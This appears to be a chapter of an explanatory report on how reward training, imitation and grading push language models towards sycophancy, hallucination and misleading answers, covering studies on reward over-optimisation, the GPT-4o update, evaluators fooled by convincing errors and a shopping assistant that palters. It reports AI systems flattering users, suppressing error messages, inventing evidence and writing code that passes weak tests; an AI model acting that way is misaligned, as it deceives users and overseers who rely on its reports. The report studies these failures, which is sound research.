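Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Their idealised theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and a training algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on marriage advice might change its answers about astronomy.

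### When the score rises and quality falls

Researchers studied reward over-optimisation, a more general version of the problem, before they had a theory of sycophancy. It occurs when a policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while the quality that the reward is supposed to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

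The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N selection,
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a / 2b. The researchers chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what would happen up to N = 60,000.

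Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping training early would, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be related to the answers that optimisation favours. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a reward that is always wrong by the same amount. Selecting by that reward does no harm because it still ranks every answer correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers. *Reward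 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines with DPO, which leaves out the reward model.

A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) became less accurate almost from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After the full run, its answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it now got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

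Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most about

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p·M)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(p·M), moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

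Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best attainable gold score grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, log M for 99.0% and √M for 80.3%. Extra data therefore bring diminishing returns. If p is ignored, 500 times as many comparisons raise the theoretical limit by only about 40%. They reweighted or selected from existing answers and did not train a policy, so the formula still needs testing in real training runs.

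More data would not remove a bias that the judges share. In both experiments the gold model supplied the labels and defined quality, so extra comparisons brought the proxy closer to true quality. But if human judges prefer the Great Wall endorsement 60% of the time, extra comparisons only make the estimate of the 0.41 gap more precise. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and still find that the policy becomes more sycophantic.

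Sycophancy can also increase before overall quality starts to fall. Many prompts contain no false belief, and training may improve the model's answers to those while making it agree with more of the false beliefs in other prompts. A developer who stopped training when average quality peaked could still release a more sycophantic model.

### Adding rewards together

When developers combine several rewards, the gap in the total is the weighted sum of the separate gaps. Take two invented signals for the Great Wall question. The main signal scores the endorsement 0.4 points below the correction, and a signal based on user feedback scores it 0.6 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total gap is

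0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.20,

so training reduces endorsement. With equal weights the gap is +0.10 and training increases it. At β = 4, a policy that started at 30% would end at 16% in the first case and 39% in the second. The direction changes when the weight on user feedback passes 0.4.

Two changes that are each harmless alone can together make training favour the endorsement over the correction. Suppose one team raises the weight on user feedback from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers the weight on the main signal from 0.8 to 0.7. The endorsement's total score is then 0.10 below the correction's. Another team keeps the original weights but changes the main signal so that it scores the endorsement only 0.2 points below the correction. The endorsement's total is then 0.04 below. A test of either change alone would find that training still favours the correction. With both changes, the endorsement's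 total is 0.04 above the correction's, so training favours the endorsement.

Meta has published a test of different reward weights on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that about 0.1% of messages receive. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight on Love of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding the scores for every answer, but the weights still determined how much each reward influenced the model.

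In a live test, Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and when optimised too strongly it learned to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". The Love reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this, which worked only if that reward had enough weight. The experiment shows that a model can get worse at its other objectives as a user signal is given more weight, though it didn't measure false beliefs directly.

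### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known sycophantic update, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, used a similar signal. Like the company's other major updates to the model, it combined many small training changes that staff had often tested separately. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

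Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had not asked these testers to look for it, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

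The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the newspaper's report, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, drawing on the same report, writes that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The Star's version of the report, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes earlier warning signs. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

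OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations, so it edited the system prompt and then rolled the update back. Altman wrote that the company had "missed the mark", as The Decoder reported.

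In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it published a longer account. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

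This explanation closely matches the arithmetic of summed rewards, but it is OpenAI's own tentative judgement. In its statements, OpenAI gives no weights or reward gaps and doesn't describe repeating the training without the thumbs signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the shift came from that signal and how much from the other changes.

The A/B test's failure to give a warning is easier to explain. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward. If users like answers that agree with them, a more sycophantic model will do well in both training and the test. An independent check would need to compare the answers with the facts, or at least with the judgement of people who had no stake in them.

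OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let some users try models early and give feedback. It also said that problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliable behaviour could now block a launch, even when the A/B test results looked good.

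## What happens when evaluators cannot check the answer

A labeller who doubts the Great Wall story can look it up in a minute, but other answers take much longer to check. A program may fail only on unusual inputs, and a summary may leave out the paragraph that mattered most. Labellers then have to judge by what they can see, so a model can get more reward by making its errors harder to see.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability c. An evaluator approves every correct answer and notices a wrong one with probability d. The share of answers that the evaluator approves is then

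1 − (1 − c) · d.

When half of a model's answers are correct (c = 0.5) and the evaluator notices 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.6), the evaluator approves 70% of all answers. Halving the model's error rate would raise this to 85%, and so would halving the evaluator's chance of noticing an error. Both changes earn the same reward, so training favours whichever the model can make more easily. On problems the model can't solve, it can increase its reward only by making its errors harder to notice.

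### Hidden errors and needless proof

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what an assistant did. In the paper's model, the assistant's actions lead to a sequence of events with a true value, G. The evaluator sees some of these events, forms a belief about the rest and estimates the value of the sequence as G_obs. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with estimates in place of true values. Given unlimited data, RLHF therefore favours the policy with the highest average estimate, J_obs, while the developer wants the highest average true value, J.

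The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a trained policy can fail compared with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the evaluator is more mistaken. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, because the assistant puts too much effort into proving that it did good work. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

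They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, the truly best policy isn't best-looking, and each event always produces the same observation. The reason is that

J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error.

Switching from the policy that performs best to the one that looks best to evaluators raises apparent performance (J_obs) and lowers true performance (J), so the gap between them grows. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

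The main example is an assistant that has installed graphics drivers and must now install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation leaves an error message there unless the assistant has added a short command to suppress it. Suppose the assistant loses 5 points for a visible failure and 6 for a hidden one, because the user would want to know about the failure.

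If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it, which loses no points, or it failed and hid the failure. An evaluator who gives the second explanation probability h expects a loss of 6h points, and so prefers the silent log to the error message whenever h is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure prefers the silent log, because its expected loss is 4.8 points, compared with 5 for the error message.

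Making the evaluator more suspicious removes this incentive but can create another. If the installation will probably fail, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping also produces a silent log, which a very suspicious evaluator marks down. RLHF then favours attempting the installation with error messages switched on, even though the attempt isn't worth making.

In a second example, no level of trust leads to the right behaviour. The assistant has to install NumPy, a programming library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. Suppose success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, a long log that proves success takes off 1, and the installation works half the time. A quiet installation is the best choice because it is worth 2 points on average, compared with 1.5 for an installation with the long log and 0 for skipping it. But an evaluator who sees no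 message, and believes with probability t that NumPy is installed, gives 5t points. Skipping the installation never leaves a message, so it always earns 5t, while a quiet attempt earns 5t only half the time and otherwise leaves a visible error. RLHF therefore favours skipping the installation if t is above 0.3 and producing the long log if t is below 0.3.

Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the evaluator's limited view. They gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what a simulated evaluator would believe on seeing each log. In four test cases based on these examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it three times. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed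 error messages, so the algorithm cannot infer from the evaluator's choices how differently they value the two. In practice, developers also don't know exactly what each labeller believes.

A chat assistant can influence the evaluator through the explanation it writes. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on what the assistant says about it.

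### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests. They also used a reading task, with questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice.

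The researchers started with Llama-2-7B for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and trained each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the reading task: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading-comprehension questions, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers screened out careless applicants and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer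 came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect that row. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

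Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the programming result. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming, which means the averages weren't produced by a few gullible people. But the programming result has weaker statistical support because only ten programmers took part (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading experiment).

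Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, which they checked using the known answers and the full sets of unit tests. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of their wrong answers rose much less. The increase in misleading answers therefore seems to come from the gap between the reward and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

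### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but its later inventions were more persuasive. When asked about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the earlier model defended the wrong option with a loose argument about publishers' savings. The later model offered apparent quotations, with named economists and precise figures for the gain to national economies, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. An early argument might also begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. The later arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

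Programs the model wrote after training often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote but failed most of the full set. In one case, the evaluator rejected a program from before training that passed 58.3% of the full tests and accepted one from after training that passed 26.8%. The first program had a clear structure, which made its mistake easy to find. The second used nested loops and conditions without helper functions, so the evaluator gave up reading it and relied on tests. Programs written after training also contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

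A model could learn these habits without representing the evaluators. The reward required programs to pass simple tests, and the evaluators also wrote simple tests, so programs that did well on the reward's tests also did well on the evaluators'. The loss of readability is harder to explain this way, although the reward did nothing to prevent it.

The reading experiment may also have a flaw, because the model may not have seen the passage it was arguing about. Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data lists the question and the two options as the model's input, but not the passage, and the task-specific reward model's input doesn't include the passage either. If the summary is complete, inventing evidence was an obvious way to earn reward, since the model couldn't see the text and the reward model couldn't check its quotations. The result would then be weaker evidence about assistants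 that can read the document. But the summary may be abbreviated, because Wen and colleagues also describe the model picking real fragments from the passage.

The task-specific reward model had learned from labellers with no time limit. The model trained with it still produced arguments that misled the timed evaluators, so giving labellers more time didn't solve the problem here.

Wen and colleagues then adapted an existing probe to look for signs of the errors in the programming model's internal activity. Other researchers had used the original probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It had separated the sleeper agent's good and bad programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. Even the improved probe did no better than chance on the model trained with the ordinary reward.

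This may be because the sleeper agent had an internal switch between two ways of working, which a probe could find, while a model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests needs no such switch. But the failure of one kind of probe doesn't rule out other internal signs of error.

These early results come from two tasks and models with about 7 billion parameters. They show that the effect can occur with a plausible reward, but the percentages are not estimates for current assistants, which are more capable and often also receive rewards for correctness. Evaluators with more expertise or time might also make fewer mistakes.

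### A sales assistant that nearly always says yes

An AI shopping assistant can mislead a customer even when it has the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Machine Bullshit*, using simulated online shopping. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the simulation, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but sees only the prices of three options. The assistant also has a list of each product's features.

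The researchers varied this list so that the feature was present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model read each answer and recorded what the assistant claimed about the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present, before and after training for customer satisfaction.

| Product information | Before training | After training |
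|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant answered that it didn't know in 62.3% of the unspecified cases before training, but in only 9.7% afterwards. If the three situations were equally common, the product information would have supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. The older Llama-2-7B changed in a similar way.

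The feedback in this training came from a language model rather than people, though the paper calls the method RLHF. The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), earlier work by largely the same group. In that work, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, read conversations with two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. It was given the customer's needs, but not whether the products met them. The researchers checked its choices by showing each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten, though that is a small sample. The assistants received no separate reward for accuracy, so the experiment tests what happens when satisfaction is the only goal.

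The training also made answers vaguer and more selective. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, increased by 57.8%, as judged by a language model. In one case, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The original model correctly recommended the cheapest vacuum with that filter. The trained model recommended a cheaper one whose filter type was unspecified. It wrote that this vacuum "may meet your requirement" and praised its bagless design, and mentioned the suitable vacuum only as a more expensive option.

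Paltering also harmed customers more after training. Liang and colleagues scored each decision as −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. With the other tactics held fixed, paltering lowered this score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after. These figures are less certain than the counts of positive claims, because people often disagree about what counts as paltering. When ten people judged each of 30 answers, they agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

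### Does the model still know the facts?

The trained assistant might have become worse at reading the product list, or it might still be able to read it and no longer report what it says. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They treated this number as the model's belief and compared it with what the assistant told the customer. Their Bullshit Index is

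1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the belief and the claim, counting a positive claim as 1 and a negative one as 0. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly, and 1 if the two are uncorrelated. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, but then r is negative, which identifies the pattern as lying.

Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims increased especially sharply where the model's own probability was low. Liang and colleagues attribute the change more to the model no longer being committed to reporting the truth than to confusion about it.

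This is reasonable evidence that the trained model could still extract the facts when asked in a different way, but weaker evidence about what happened while it was answering the customer. The "belief" is itself the model's answer to a question that forces a choice between yes and no, even when the list doesn't specify the feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. A model with a strong tendency to say yes to customers could produce the same results without using the product list when it answers.

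The facts also still had some effect on the assistant's claims. It claimed the feature 30 percentage points less often when the feature was absent than when it was present. The index doesn't distinguish well between an assistant that ignores the truth and one that takes it into account but leans strongly towards saying yes.

### Changing the prompt

Liang and colleagues also tested whether instructions could make finished models more or less misleading. They wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as a car seller or a financial adviser, and used the same kind of AI judge. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering did not reliably help. It increased GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers, but the effect on unverified claims ranged from a 16.4% increase for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decreases for Gemini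 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

A conflict of interest had a more consistent effect. When the prompt told the assistant to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, all four kinds of misleading language became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models predate the current generation, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

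The paper also reports that neither kind of prompt significantly changed the Bullshit Index, but its numbers are inconsistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper lists a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the index's formula gives 0.52 for that correlation. Until someone resolves this, we can't tell from this result whether prompts affect indifference to truth.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

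A customer who rates an assistant right after the conversation must guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's answer influences that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues therefore collected feedback after the evaluator had learned the outcome. They used a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its result, because waiting for real purchases would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical.

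An immediate rating reflects how good an outcome the answer leads the customer to expect. A hindsight rating reflects how good an outcome the simulator predicts for the customer. The answer can raise an immediate rating by improving the customer's decision or merely by raising their expectations. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the answer can raise a hindsight rating only by changing the decision. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant's wording doesn't affect them. But an assistant could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

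The researchers compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
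|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a survey at the end of the conversation would not have shown the difference between the assistants. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

The study was still quite artificial. Participants chose from a few fixed questions, read answers the researchers had generated in advance, and didn't spend their own money on the products. With only ten scenarios, a few unusual products could also affect the averages.

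Some results suggest that the benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, where higher scores are better, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version with immediate feedback 0.43, and the version with hindsight 0.50. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less, rising from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and falling to 0.667 with hindsight.

Hindsight works best when the consequences of a false answer appear soon and are easy to recognise. A buyer who was told the wrong screen resolution can discover the error on the first evening, but the effects of bad pension advice may take decades to appear. Someone who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may never have reason to check.

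### Helping evaluators find the errors

When a computer can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did in their comparison. But this improves only what the check covers. In the reading task, the reward depended on the chosen option, not the argument, so the model chose correctly more often but its explanations remained unconvincing. Evaluators often responded that they were unsure.

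For other answers, AI tools could help evaluators look for mistakes. Wen and colleagues list several approaches, including splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a second model criticise the answer and having two models debate it. Better test cases would address a weakness in the programming experiment, where the evaluators' tests were too simple. But when Wen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024, they found that most studies hadn't tested whether such help catches errors that mislead people.

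Lang and colleagues mention that developers could also pay for thorough checks of some answers and combine the results with cheaper judgements of the rest. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the model about whatever they can't see, such as whether it suppressed an error message. Evaluators would then need a way to know whether the model's reply matched its internal information, which Lang and colleagues described as an unsolved problem.

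## What models learn before any preferences are applied

Labellers can only choose between answers that the model gives. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) have already shaped those answers, and both can teach the model to mislead users.

### Habits that come from imitation

Writers seldom say that they don't know something. People who don't know the answer to a question on a forum usually don't reply, so most questions in the training text are followed by an answer. When a writer does say "I don't know", the phrase reflects a gap in that writer's knowledge, so learning to produce it as often as writers do teaches a model nothing about the gaps in its own knowledge.

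Pre-training can also teach a model to answer questions as if their false premises were true. Most people who ask why something happens are right that it happens, so the text after a "why" question usually gives a reason. Because pre-training rewards accurate predictions of that text, a model may learn to give a reason whether or not the premise is true. It may then explain why you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, even though you can't.

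SFT can strengthen both habits. If every demonstration does what the prompt asks, the model has no example of an assistant that admits ignorance or rejects a premise. Demonstrations may also contain facts that the model didn't learn in pre-training. If a demonstrator looks up an obscure chemist's date of birth and includes it in an answer, training makes the model more likely to give that date, but it can also teach the model to give exact dates for people it has no information about.

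Gekhman and colleagues studied this problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods from a language model. According to the summary of the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on new information can at first reduce hallucinations and later increase them. The length of training therefore matters as well as the choice of examples.

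### Why a good base model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pre-training leads models to make false statements even if the training text contains no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their argument compares generating statements with the simpler task of recognising valid ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

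rate of false statements ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because scaling those probabilities up or down to close a gap would improve the model's predictions. If the classifier does no better than chance, the bound is close to 100%.

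Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has no way of knowing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, so a model is unlikely to get it wrong, but some people's birthdays appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

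The exact theorem subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, 2/|E| and the sampling term add up to about two percentage points, so the minimum would be about 18% for a well-calibrated model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the argument that left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

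The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. The Great Wall story is simpler to explain. People have often written it down, and base models repeat common errors. Other mistakes happen because a model is bad at the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one.

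Kalai and colleagues dispute some researchers' conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their lower bound on errors holds only for models that match their training text well. Later training could therefore teach a model to admit ignorance more often than the text does.

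### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues think that later training often fails to do so because of how developers grade models. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth 0, so guessing pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess is worth

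0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8,

and abstaining is better. In general, if the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t) points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Right-or-wrong grading can also rank the less honest of two models higher. Suppose both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 3 right and 27 wrong. The guessing model scores 73 points and the abstaining model scores 70, despite the 27 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 46 and the abstaining model would still score 70.

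Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Training rewards can have the same flaw. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison, a convincing error can no longer score higher than a correct answer, but a wild guess still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

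A guessed date may be the model's best estimate, but it misleads users because the answer leaves out how uncertain the guess is. Users can't tell a date with a 10% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks should state a penalty and a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. They reply to several possible objections:

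- Separate tests for hallucination might seem enough, but a model that does well on a few of them would still lose points on all the others for admitting doubt.
- Web search reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. Search also doesn't help a model count letters.
- Any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. But if the instructions state it, one model can adapt to every threshold, and developers don't have to agree on a single value.

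They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out subtler ways to express doubt, such as hedging or asking a question.

The weakest part of the argument is the link from benchmarks to behaviour. The arithmetic shows which answers a developer would encourage to top the rankings, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two kinds of scoring and compare them. A model might also learn to abstain only when the instructions mention a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary conversations.

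### Training a model to sound warm

Fine-tuning meant only to change a model's tone can also make the model less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The details here come from their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

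The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote each chatbot answer in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o and four open models of roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten answers. To measure warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how much more likely an answer was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". Most of the increase in warmth came in the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models at that point.

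The tests covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, with 125 questions on conspiracy theories and 500 on each of the other subjects. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

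The gap in error rates between warm and original models was larger when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher. When the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief, it was 11.9 points higher.

Several checks support the conclusion that warmth was responsible:

- **Ability:** Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
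- **Safety:** They refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Length:** Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself:** The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

The cold models are the most useful comparison because they rule out general damage from fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. Warm human writing may therefore contain more of both, and a model that learns the warm style may also learn to soften truths and tell white lies. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

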